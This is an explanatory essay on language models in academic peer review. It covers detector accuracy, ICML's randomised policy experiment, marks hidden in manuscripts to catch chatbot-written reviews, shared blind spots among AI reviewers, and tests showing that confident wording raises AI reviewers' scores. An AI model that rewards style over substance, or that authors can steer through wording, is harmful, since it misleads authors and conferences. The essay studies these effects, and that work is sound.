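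Referees also admit to using language models when surveyed anonymously. In Kim and colleagues' survey after ICML 2026, 662 of 1,311 referees (50.5%) said they had used one at some point in the review process. Most respondents had worked under a rule that forbade it.

### How detection works

The estimates from 2024 and 2025 rely on word counts. Language models use some words far more often than people do, so the mix of words in a large body of text reveals roughly how much of it came from a model. The method treats the text as a blend:

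p(w) = (1 − α) × h(w) + α × m(w)

Here h(w) is how often the word w appears in human reviews, m(w) is how often it appears in model-written ones, and α is the model's share of the text. The researchers choose the α that best fits all the observed words. Suppose a word appears once per 10,000 words in human reviews and 21 times in model-written ones. If it appears three times per 10,000 words in a conference's reviews, α is 10%. The method works well across thousands of reviews, but its estimate for a single review is rough because a review has only a few hundred words. Sharma and colleagues still need to classify individual reviews, so they call a review AI-assisted if its α is above 15%.

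Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on human texts and model-written counterparts. They label a new text "human", "mixed" or "AI", and they are good at telling a purely human review from a purely machine-written one. When Pangram screened all the ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, it labelled none as fully AI-generated.

The difficult cases lie in between. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models produce other versions with different amounts of human input. These are the results on the harder part of their test, which used newer models and more varied prompts:

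| How the review came about | Pangram label "AI" | GPTZero label "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points, with the paper at hand | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Many conferences allow polishing but not much else, so the second row matters most to an honest referee. NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews. If referees had polished all of them in the permitted way, a 3% error rate would have produced about 2,250 false accusations. Error rates also vary with the model that does the polishing. Pangram's ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 to 5.5% for Qwen-3. Free detectors, which measure how predictable a text is to a language model, were worse at catching fully machine-written reviews. The best caught only about 70%.

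A language model asked to polish a review can also add new criticisms without the referee noticing. This often happened when the referee attached the paper, set a generous word limit or forgot to ask the model to preserve the content. Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews polished in these ways as AI.

### Is 21% too high?

Saha and colleagues say that the 21% figure probably overstates the share of fully AI-generated ICLR reviews, but their results suggest that careful polishing is not the main reason. Even if people had written all the other reviews and then polished them carefully, the detector would have mislabelled about 3% of those as fully AI-generated, and the true share would still be about 19%.

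Reviews that began as a referee's notes are a bigger problem. Suppose one of our student's referees reads her paper, decides that the experiments are too small and the proof is hard to follow, and has a chatbot expand these two points into a page. Pangram will almost certainly label the result "AI", although the opinions are the referee's. Nobody knows how many of the 15,899 reviews were written this way. The detector's figure is therefore reasonably good evidence of how often a model wrote the text, but much weaker evidence of how often the opinions came from a model.

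Emi argues that referees were delegating their judgement to AI as well as their wording, because they gave higher scores in reviews with more AI text. If they were using AI only to reword their opinions, he reasons, average scores would be the same. This would follow if the referees who used AI were otherwise like those who didn't, but a referee who is short of time or unsure of the topic may be more likely both to use a chatbot and to give a safe, middling score.

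### Two rules at ICML 2026

An experiment can separate the effect of a rule about AI from the kind of person who uses it. ICML had banned language models in reviewing in 2025. For 2026 it surveyed past referees, found them divided, and adopted two policies for its main track:

- The conservative policy forbade any use of language models, apart from unintended use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers.
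- The permissive policy allowed a referee to use a model to understand the paper and related work, and to polish the review. The referee could not ask it to judge quality, find strengths or weaknesses, suggest questions or an outline, or write the review.

For 7,041 of the 23,918 papers, authors insisted on the conservative policy. Among the 16,824 referees who gave a preference, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one, and the rest accepted either.

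Kim and colleagues randomised both papers and referees without overriding these preferences. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy, they moved a random 10% (1,686) to the conservative one. They also randomised referees who accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, placing 1,008 under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive one. In 940 cases a paper had a referee from each group, so the researchers could compare two reviews of the same paper.

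| Outcome | Papers moved to the conservative policy | Papers left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average referee confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The rule made almost no difference to scores or decisions. In the comparison of referees on the same paper, scores also differed by only 0.002 points. Both results are somewhat uncertain. With 1,686 papers in the smaller group, the permissive policy could have lowered the acceptance rate by nearly three percentage points or raised it by nearly two.

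Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Area chairs rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but half of this advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. In the comparison of referees on the same paper, the quality ratings did not differ.

### What the experiment measured

The experiment measured the effect of a policy, which differs from the effect of using a model because many referees broke the rules. In the survey, 22.5% of referees under the conservative policy (165 of 732) reported using a language model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% used one, and 36.5% (155 of 425) reported at least one forbidden use. About a quarter had brainstormed feedback or questions with a model, and 15% had asked it for strengths or weaknesses. The policy didn't address some uses, such as checking technical correctness, which 41% of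 the permissive group had used a model for. Referees who admitted to doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known what was allowed.

The true figures may be higher. The organisers did not invite referees they had already caught, and the most conscientious referees were more likely to respond. Referees with a "Gold" award for good reviewing made up 41% of respondents but only 25% of all referees. Weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results, but weighting can't correct for people who didn't want to admit what they had done.

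Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each randomised group. It classified 48.2% of the reviews under the conservative policy as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive one. The ban therefore changed how some referees wrote, but about half of the reviews under it still showed signs of AI text.

This dilutes any effect that AI use might have. If the rule affects scores only by changing how many referees use a model, then

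effect of the rule = (share using a model under permission − share using one under the ban) × effect of use

If everyone had obeyed the ban and everyone with permission had used a model, the rule's effect on scores would equal the effect of using a model. If the shares of referees using a model differ by only 10 percentage points between the two groups, the rule's effect is a tenth of the effect of use. Dividing the measured difference in scores and its margin of error by the gap in use gives an estimate of the effect of use and its margin of error. In the comparison of referees, the 95% confidence interval for the rule's effect on scores runs from −0.07 to 0.07.

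| Measure of use | Under the ban | With permission | Gap | Largest effect of use compatible with the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referees who report any use | 22.5% | 91.5% | 69 points | 0.10 points |
| Reviews with AI text, according to Pangram | 51.8% | 64.6% | 13 points | 0.55 points |

If the survey's figures for model use are right, using a model hardly affects a paper's score. If the detector's figures are right, it could raise or lower the score by half a point on a six-point scale, and the experiment would probably have missed it. The survey probably overstates the difference in model use between the policies, because it includes referees who chose their policy and were therefore more likely to follow it. But the detector analyzes only the text of a review, so it classifies a review as human-written if the referee asked a chatbot for the paper's weaknesses and wrote them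 up in her own words, and it may not do so if she only had a model correct her English.

The comparison of papers is even more diluted, because a paper under the permissive policy could also have conservative referees. Judging by the conference's totals, permissive referees wrote only about 60% of the reviews for these papers.

The experiment is still good evidence for an organiser deciding whether to allow limited AI use, because the referees at the next conference will break the rules too. It provides little evidence about what would happen if referees stopped judging the papers themselves.

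Of the referees who used a model, 76% said they spent less time on reviews and 76% said they wrote better ones, although 12.5% said reviewing took longer. These are impressions, and Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate the benefits of AI. But these reports are relevant to the shortage of referees, which the official trials did not address.

### Studies that found higher scores

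Studies of past reviews have found that AI-assisted ones are more generous. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) examined all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 submissions to ICLR 2024 and classified at least 15.8% of them as AI-assisted, according to Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*. When an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of pairs. The study also matched papers with similar topics and scores, only one of which had an AI-assisted review. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) puts the effects at about 0.14 points in the score and a 3.1% increase in the probability of acceptance.

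Sharma and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap for ICLR 2024 and 2025. Scores for human-written papers were about 0.25 points higher in AI-assisted reviews, on a scale from 1 to 10, both across papers and within the same paper. The researchers judged each paper's quality by the score of a human referee whom they left out of the comparison. When that referee gave a paper 3 or less, scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher, but for accepted papers there was almost no gap. AI-assisted reviews also at first seemed to favour AI-assisted papers, but most of that effect came from the same leniency towards weak submissions, among which AI-assisted papers were more common.

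In the same study, GPT-4o reviewed ICLR 2025 papers by itself. Its scores for human-written papers were 1.6 points higher than the referees', and it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. Referees who used AI gave scores much closer to those of other referees than to GPT-4o's. Most of them apparently either didn't copy the model's score or had asked it only for help with the text.

Area chairs use models as well, and 49% of their written summaries for ICLR 2025 showed signs of AI text. Among papers with the same scores, those with AI-assisted summaries were somewhat more likely to be accepted, by about five percentage points for a paper with an otherwise even chance. The area chairs can't simply have been following a model's advice, though, because GPT-4o accepted 44 of 230 papers when it wrote its own summaries from their reviews, whereas the conference had accepted 107.

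### Why the results may differ

Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between referees. Referees who use AI may be busier, less expert or more lenient, and so might have given higher scores anyway. ICML's randomisation removes this problem, which remains in the studies of past reviews.

An equally plausible explanation is that the ICML rule may have changed AI use too little for the experiment to detect an effect on scores. A gap of 0.25 points on ICLR's scale corresponds to about 0.14 on ICML's shorter one. If AI use raised scores by that much, the rule would have changed them by about 0.10 if the survey's gap in AI use is right, which the experiment would probably have detected, but by only about 0.02 if Pangram's is right, which is far too small to detect. So the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

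The studies also examine different kinds of use. A word-count method identifies reviews in which a model supplied much of the wording, while the ICML experiment compares a ban on models with permission to use them for reading and polishing. Referees in 2024 and 2025 were using models such as GPT-4o, which was generous to weak papers. Some current models score more severely than human referees, as GPT-5.5 did on the 504 ICLR papers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, so a referee who relies on one today might give a lower score.

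### What reviews discuss

AI use could change the content of reviews without changing their scores. Wu and colleagues studied 188,198 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews written between 2016 and 2025. A program labelled each sentence by its subject, such as summary, clarity, originality, soundness or replicability (whether others could repeat the work). After ChatGPT appeared, reviews became longer and more fluent, with more space given to summary and clarity and less to originality and replicability. The change in writing style was stronger among referees who reported low confidence.

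A comparison over time can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because these conferences also grew enormously and recruited many new referees. But the same differences were clearer between AI-assisted and other reviews, which fits earlier findings that off-the-shelf models rarely questioned novelty. The differences could also arise if referees have a chatbot write only the summary, which is the easiest part of a review to delegate. Their reviews would then look AI-assisted and have longer summaries, so originality would take up a smaller share of each review even if the referee wrote just as much about originality.

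The topics that AI-assisted reviews discussed were only weakly related to their scores, so AI assistance may hurt authors more than it affects decisions. Our student would learn less about whether her idea is new and read more about what her own paper says.

### Marked manuscripts at ICML

ICML enforced its ban by marking the manuscripts so that the organisers could recognise some reviews that a chatbot had produced from the file. They did not use an AI-text detector, so the errors described above don't apply. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 referees who had agreed not to use language models. Someone checked each case by hand. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban.

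The ICML organisers deleted the flagged reviews. They also deleted all reviews by the 51 referees who had used a model in more than half of their reviews, and removed those referees from the pool. Of the 506 referees, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers reviewed, and they received the heaviest penalty. ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they were the designated referee, about 2% of all submissions. Agarwal and colleagues had warned before the conference that referees who failed in their duties might have their own papers rejected.

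The case for this is that the referees had agreed to the rule, and nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the conservative one. Authors had also chosen the conservative policy for many of the papers and had reason to expect the conference to enforce it. The organisers said that the referees had broken their agreement, and did not claim that the flagged reviews were bad.

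*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog essay, calls the affair farcical and points out that only 74 of the 500 past referees who received the final survey on the two policies answered it. It argues that a process this large and arbitrary pushes people towards chatbots, that punishing a few hundred referees doesn't fix anything, and that next year's referees will check for marks. The evidence partly supports the essay. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the method is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless cases. The 506 referees were about 5% of those under the ban, while more than four times that share of the survey's respondents admitted to using a model. About 10% of the referees who answered also couldn't say which policy they had been under, although the reviewing site had displayed it beside every paper.

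But the ban seemed to reduce the crudest behaviour. The same check flagged 1.5% of reviews under the conservative policy and 2.9% under the permissive one, where the organisers took no action. Some of that difference arose because referees chose the policy that suited their habits.

### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS 2026 also marked its papers, but for a different reason. It forbids referees to upload manuscripts to outside chatbots because that breaches confidentiality. Referees may still use chatbots for background research, and volunteers in a separate NeurIPS trial can consult a model on the reviewing site. The Scientist (2026) describes the protests that followed when referees noticed the marks.

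When Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found the marks in a paper he was reviewing, he assumed its authors had planted them to manipulate AI reviewers. He initially rejected the paper, and changed his mind only after he found marks in a second one. Other referees may have made the same mistake without discovering it, in which case a measure against careless reviewing harmed innocent authors. The organisers say they have told every referee who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but that doesn't help with referees who never asked.

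Auer also objects on principle. "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects," he wrote. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the marks in all four of her assigned papers and in the conference's copy of her own paper. She thinks referees take too much of the blame because they are the most visible part of a system with larger problems.

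Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared its method with NeurIPS, says that researchers at ICML gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews. He is also a co-author of the ICML experiment and of Saha and colleagues' study of detectors. This is his impression, but the survey partly supports it, since several respondents praised the marks. They also called the marks "already obsolete" because referees and newer models could now avoid them.

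## Do AI reviewers share the same blind spots?

Journals and conferences collect several reviews because referees notice different things and make different mistakes, so a second AI review adds much less if it repeats the mistakes of the first. If two of our student's four referees privately ask a chatbot for her paper's weaknesses, she may receive nearly the same opinion twice. A conference that had several AI reviewers judge each paper would face this problem with every submission.

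### What averaging removes

Treat a referee's score as the paper's true merit plus an error, and suppose that all referees' errors have the same variance, σ². If any two referees' errors correlate at r, the average of n scores has an error with a variance of

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If each referee's error has variance σ² and any two referees' errors have correlation r, the average of n referees' scores has error variance rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n. When r is 0, averaging four referees halves the typical size of the error compared with using one. When r is 0.5, four referees reduce it by only 21%, and a hundred by 29%. As n grows, the variance approaches rσ², the part of the error that all the referees share. Averaging mostly offsets one referee's bad mood, but it can't reveal a false lemma in an appendix that all four referees skipped.

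The same formula gives the variance of an average of raw scores. Nobody knows a paper's true merit, so researchers usually measure the correlation between reviewers' scores instead of between their errors. That correlation reflects both shared mistakes and shared insight.

### Three AI reviewers or three hundred

In the 60-paper experiment in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with those of single human referees. Let h be the correlation between an AI reviewer and a human referee, and r the correlation between two AI reviewers. If all the scores have the same spread, the average of n AI reviewers correlates with a human referee at

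h√n / √[1 + (n − 1)r]

With h at 0.15 and r at 0.49, three AI reviewers reach 0.15 × 1.73 / 1.41, or about 0.18. Adding more reviewers cannot raise this above 0.15/√0.49, or about 0.21. The table extends the calculation to human and mixed panels, using the correlation of 0.14 between two human referees in the same sample.

| Reviewers whose scores are averaged | Expected correlation with one more human referee |
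|---|---|
| 1 AI | 0.15 |
| 3 AI | 0.18 |
| Unlimited AI | 0.21 |
| 1 human | 0.14 |
| 1 human and 2 AI | 0.21 |
| 2 humans and 1 AI | 0.22 |
| 3 humans | 0.21 |
| Unlimited humans | 0.37 |

Three human referees would predict a fourth's assessment about as well as an unlimited number of AI reviewers would. A single AI reviewer does not make a panel of three worse at this prediction, because its deviations have little in common with the humans' deviations.

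The calculation assumes that every additional AI reviewer differs from the others as much as GPT-5.1 differs from Claude. Few companies make models this good, and scores from repeated runs of one model would probably be more alike. The sample of 60 papers is also small, so the true correlation between the two models could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.66, which would put the ceiling anywhere from 0.29 down to 0.18.

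It also treats the two models as equally good, although GPT-5.1 correlated with human referees at 0.26 and Claude at 0.12. By the same calculation, averaging the two models should give a correlation of about 0.22, so adding Claude to GPT-5.1 would make the prediction worse.

Two models may agree with each other and disagree with human referees because they share a bias, or because both found a real error that the referees missed, such as a false lemma. The two cases produce the same pattern of agreement, so telling them apart requires reading the reviews.

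### Do they make the same points?

Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The maximum similarity is 1. AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. These figures are high partly because every review summarises the same paper. When the researchers kept only the weaknesses and questions, the average fell to 0.658 for human reviews but only to 0.835 for AI reviews.

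The models also reused phrases across papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, and "if not, can you comment on" in GPT-5.1's reviews of 13.3%. But among the real ICLR reviews that a detector labelled fully AI-generated, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8%. Referees use different chatbots and prompts, and some edit the results, so there is less repetition in practice than in an experiment with two models and one prompt.

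This kind of similarity can't distinguish two reviews that use the same language from two that make the same complaint. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* instead compares individual criticisms in pairs, one from each reviewer. Two AI reviewers made the same complaint about the same part of a paper in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two human referees.

Review length explains part of this sevenfold gap. The prompt limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8, and two criticisms from short lists of major concerns are more likely to match than two from long lists. Multiplying each rate by the average number of criticisms in a review gives a rough correction. Each AI criticism has about 0.9 matches in another model's review, and each human criticism has about 0.3 in another referee's, so the real gap is probably closer to threefold.

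One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the human criticisms, and three together raised 46.3%. If each had raised a random 26.9% of them, the three would have raised about 61%. The shortfall is consistent with overlap between the models, although any three readers would fall short of 61% because some criticisms are more obvious than others. For 83.0% of the human criticisms, the three AI reviewers together commented on the same part of the paper. An author who received three AI reviews instead of human ones would therefore get comments on most of the passages the referees would have criticized, but would miss about half of their criticisms.

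The scientists who rated the reviews judged that 81.8% of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers were correct, about the same as the 84.4% for those a human also raised. But they identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human referees did not share. Three of these accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: knowing too little about a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long papers, and treating minor issues too severely. Three models on a panel would probably make the same mistakes.

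### Are real reviews becoming more alike?

Referees' private use of chatbots could make human panels behave more like AI panels. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured this at ICLR and several other venues. An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the problems raised in each review and then identified which reviews of the same paper raised the same ones. Overlap is the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the shorter list.

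At ICLR, the average overlap between two reviews of a paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews did not get shorter, but the average number of problems that a third review added to those raised by the other two fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Most of a third referee's points are therefore still new.

MELD, a detector of AI text, helps link the change to chatbots. Among reviews of the same ICLR paper in 2026 and 2027, two reviews that MELD flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two that it didn't. Similar wording might make two reviews easier to match, so Gusev had a model polish or rewrite pairs of old human reviews while keeping their points. This raised overlap by less than one percentage point. Gusev also checked whether MELD simply flags referees who make common complaints, by applying it with a looser threshold to reviews written before ChatGPT.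 In those reviews, the gap between flagged and unflagged pairs was negative or close to zero.

Chatbots probably don't explain all of the rise. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, though some of those referees may have taken ideas from a chatbot without copying its text. MELD also flags about 40% of human reviews that a model has only polished, so a flagged pair may contain two independent opinions.

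AI systems wrote all of the study's code and text under human supervision, and GPT-6 Luna did the matching. When three other models repeated the whole analysis on a smaller sample, they found rises of 8 to 10 points, compared with Luna's 7. An error specific to Luna is therefore unlikely, but all four models could still share one.

### Would models from different companies help?

A conference could try to avoid shared mistakes by mixing models from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often different models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by being right. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random among these would agree a third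 of the time. The models agreed about 60% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

In one study, models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, replacing an AI reviewer with a better one could make a mixed panel less diverse.

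The chance baseline is too low, though. Most test writers include one especially tempting wrong answer, and some answer keys contain mistakes, so people who had never met would also agree on their wrong answers more than a third of the time. The paper gives no human figure for comparison.

In another test, which more closely resembles refereeing, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the résumés by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because if the person rated a résumé too harshly, every model would appear too generous.

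Litvak's test with planted errors in psychology papers gives more direct evidence. The systems catch different errors, since all eleven together caught many more than the best one did. However, if just the six systems with the detection rates given earlier had missed errors independently, fewer than one error in 100 would have escaped all six, but seven escaped all eleven. Some errors are harder than others for any reader, so a panel of people would also miss some of the same ones.

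Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared single models with their own system, Skepthical, which uses models from three companies. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. Some of the errors misreported what a cited paper had found. Skepthical merges reports by different companies' models, checks equations and numbers with software, and downloads the cited papers to compare them with the text. The single models in the table received Skepthical's instructions as one long prompt.

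| System | Astrophysics, all errors | Astrophysics, citation errors | Machine learning, all errors | Machine learning, citation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 18.2% | 81.1% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.3% | 20.9% | 72.2% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% | 26.7% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 46.7% | 76.7% | 53.3% |

Skepthical beat the best single model in astrophysics but not in machine learning. With a shorter version of the prompt, GPT-5.5 came within two points of Skepthical in both fields. Mixing models from different companies therefore added little to the total. Skepthical also does much more than mix models, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage came from the mixture.

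All three single models shared a blind spot for citation errors in astrophysics, which Skepthical partly avoided by reading the cited papers. A coding agent based on Claude could have downloaded the same papers but never did, and it caught only 26.7% of these errors. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, reading the cited papers gave no advantage. Giving a reviewer information that the others lack may therefore reduce a shared blind spot more than adding a model from another company.

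*ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system designed partly on this principle, which searches the literature and generates its own questions before writing a review. The developers measured how much reviews of the same paper differ, and their system scored 0.31, compared with 0.43 for human committees and at most 0.25 for the other AI systems. Models trained on referees' reports scored only 0.01 to 0.02, so running one of them three times would produce almost the same review each time. The developers think each run of their system finds slightly different papers and so raises different questions. Varied reviews aren't necessarily good ones, but the developers' automated judge also preferred ScholarPeer's.

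Training on AI-written reviews could make the problem worse. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) trained models on such reviews and found that their ratings clustered more closely and their reviews became more alike. The experiments covered one family of models and two rounds of retraining, and the paper does not consider this convergence inevitable. But the risk is practical, because a developer who trained a model on the 2026 ICLR reviews, as OpenReviewer's developers did with earlier ones, would include thousands written by chatbots unless they filtered them out.

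### When the author is also a model

Shared mistakes matter more when a language model has helped write the paper under review. Kim, Garg and colleagues had leading models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they got wrong themselves.

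Suppose a model writes a paper with 30 false claims, and a similar model reviews it. If the reviewer would get 20 of those claims wrong itself, and make the same mistake as the author in 60% of those cases, it will accept 12 false claims. A reviewer that got a random fifth of the claims wrong, and made the same mistake as the author in a third of those cases, would accept two. A reviewer may also reject a true result in original work because it contradicts one of the reviewer's own errors.

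Language-model reviewers may also favour text written by models. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models can recognise their own text and favour it. When Baumann and colleagues had GPT models rewrite papers, GPT reviewers tended to raise the papers' scores more than Claude did, which fits a preference for their own text. However, Sharma and colleagues traced most of a similar preference at ICLR to leniency towards weak papers.

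At Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, AI systems were the main authors of every paper and also the first reviewers (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). Of 315 submissions, 253 were complete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored these from 1 to 6, using the same prompt, which the organisers had tuned to match referees' scores on past ICLR papers. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The conference accepted 48.

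| Model | Average score, 253 papers | Average gap from the human expert, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The models' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48, almost the same as in Baumann and colleagues' experiment, which used different models and papers. The models still disagreed greatly about the papers' overall quality. Gemini's gap from the human experts is remarkable, because giving every paper a 3.5 would never miss an expert's score by more than 2.5 points. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the good results.

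The organisers used the AI scores to choose which papers people would read, so they could find papers the models had overrated but not papers the models had underrated. If all three models shared a blind spot and rejected a good paper because of it, no human expert would have seen that paper. The organisers could have tested for this by sending experts a random sample of the other 174 papers.

The conference also can't show whether AI reviewers prefer AI-written papers, since it had no human-written ones for comparison. Papers whose authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. This doesn't suggest a strong preference for AI work, but human experts helped choose the accepted papers and may have offset any bias in the AI scores.

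### Scattered errors and shared ones

Baumann and colleagues argue that AI reviewers' mistakes are more alike than those of human referees. Human referees have different training and interests, so their errors partly cancel out when an area chair combines their reviews. Models trained on similar data probably have similar biases, which remain after averaging. The researchers call this an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They cite Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who show theoretically that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even if each decision looks reasonable. Authors who find a way to exploit one AI reviewer may also be able to exploit others.

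The effect of a shared blind spot could extend beyond a single conference. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. If a good paper has an independent 50% chance of acceptance at each conference, the chance that at least one of three accepts it is 87.5%. If all three used AI reviewers with the same blind spot, they might all reject it for the same reason, and resubmitting it would not help.

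Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a similar situation in hiring. Up to 20 firms used language models to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Firms that all judged perfectly would interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%, so being rejected everywhere is unjust only if the shared judgement is wrong.

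Peng and Garg (2024) argue that monoculture in hiring can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and applicants with several offers can choose the job they like best. This applies less well to papers, since authors can't submit the same paper to several conferences at once and choose among acceptances. If conferences keep their acceptance rates, about as many papers will get in, but monoculture will still affect which ones. Unconventional papers have the most to lose if the models share a preference for familiar work.

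Human referees share biases too. They read the same literature, follow the same fashions and may all be impressed by a famous method or fluent writing. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that human biases are well documented, but say that without a true measure of a paper's quality, nobody can show that AI reviewers are less biased. This is a fair point about significance, but it applies less to correctness, because a theorem is either true or false and researchers can count how often two reviewers miss the same mistake.

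Independent errors can also be so large that averaging a few reviews doesn't reduce them enough. Suppose a human referee's error has a shared part with a variance of 0.2 and an independent part with a variance of 2, while both variances are 0.5 for an AI reviewer. The average of four human referees has an error variance of 0.2 + 2/4, or 0.7. The average of four AI reviewers has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/4, or about 0.63, so the AI panel is slightly more accurate. With ten reviewers of each kind, the human panel is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.4 compared with 0.55 for the AI panel.

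These variances are invented, but they show that AI reviewers could improve decisions at one conference with four reviews per paper and still make them worse across a field that relied on them everywhere. Most of the AI panel's remaining error is shared, so an AI panel at the next conference would make much the same mistakes on the same papers. A new set of human referees would give a paper a fresh chance, because most of their error is independent.

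## Can authors get better AI reviews without better science?

If many AI reviewers share a preference, authors can learn to satisfy it. Our student can't know which people will referee her paper, but she can run the chatbots that a referee might use and revise until the scores rise. Some revisions improve the research, and a good reviewer should reward those. Researchers have tested whether scores also rise when authors change only the wording, invent results, or simply insist that the reviewer is wrong.

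### Confident and hesitant versions of the same paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of their 504 ICLR 2026 papers in several styles, with instructions to preserve the claims, evidence, length and structure. One pair of versions differed in language proficiency. The "native" version had the wider vocabulary and more varied sentences that linguists associate with native English writers. The "non-native" version had a narrower range of both but no grammatical mistakes.

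The other pair differed in confidence. Linguists call words such as "may" and "appears" hedges and words such as "clearly" boosters. The confident versions averaged 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters per 1,000 words, while the hesitant ones averaged 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters. Six models reviewed every version separately and rated it from 1 to 10, with 4.5 as the cutoff for acceptance.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Average scores, confident and hesitant | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hesitant |
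|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 and 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 and 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 and 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 and 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 and 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 and 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models scored the confident versions higher, by 0.1 to 0.8 points on average. The effect on decisions depends on how close a model's scores are to the cutoff. Claude's average is almost at the cutoff, so a small shift changed many of its verdicts, whereas Gemma and Qwen accept nearly every paper in any style.

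Some of these changed verdicts are random. Claude gave the native and non-native versions the same average score, yet it accepted 7.5% of papers only in the native version and 8.5% only in the non-native one. Subtracting the last column of the table from the second-to-last removes most of this noise. The remaining net advantage for confident writing is about 18 percentage points with Claude, 12 with GLM, and 5 with both GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

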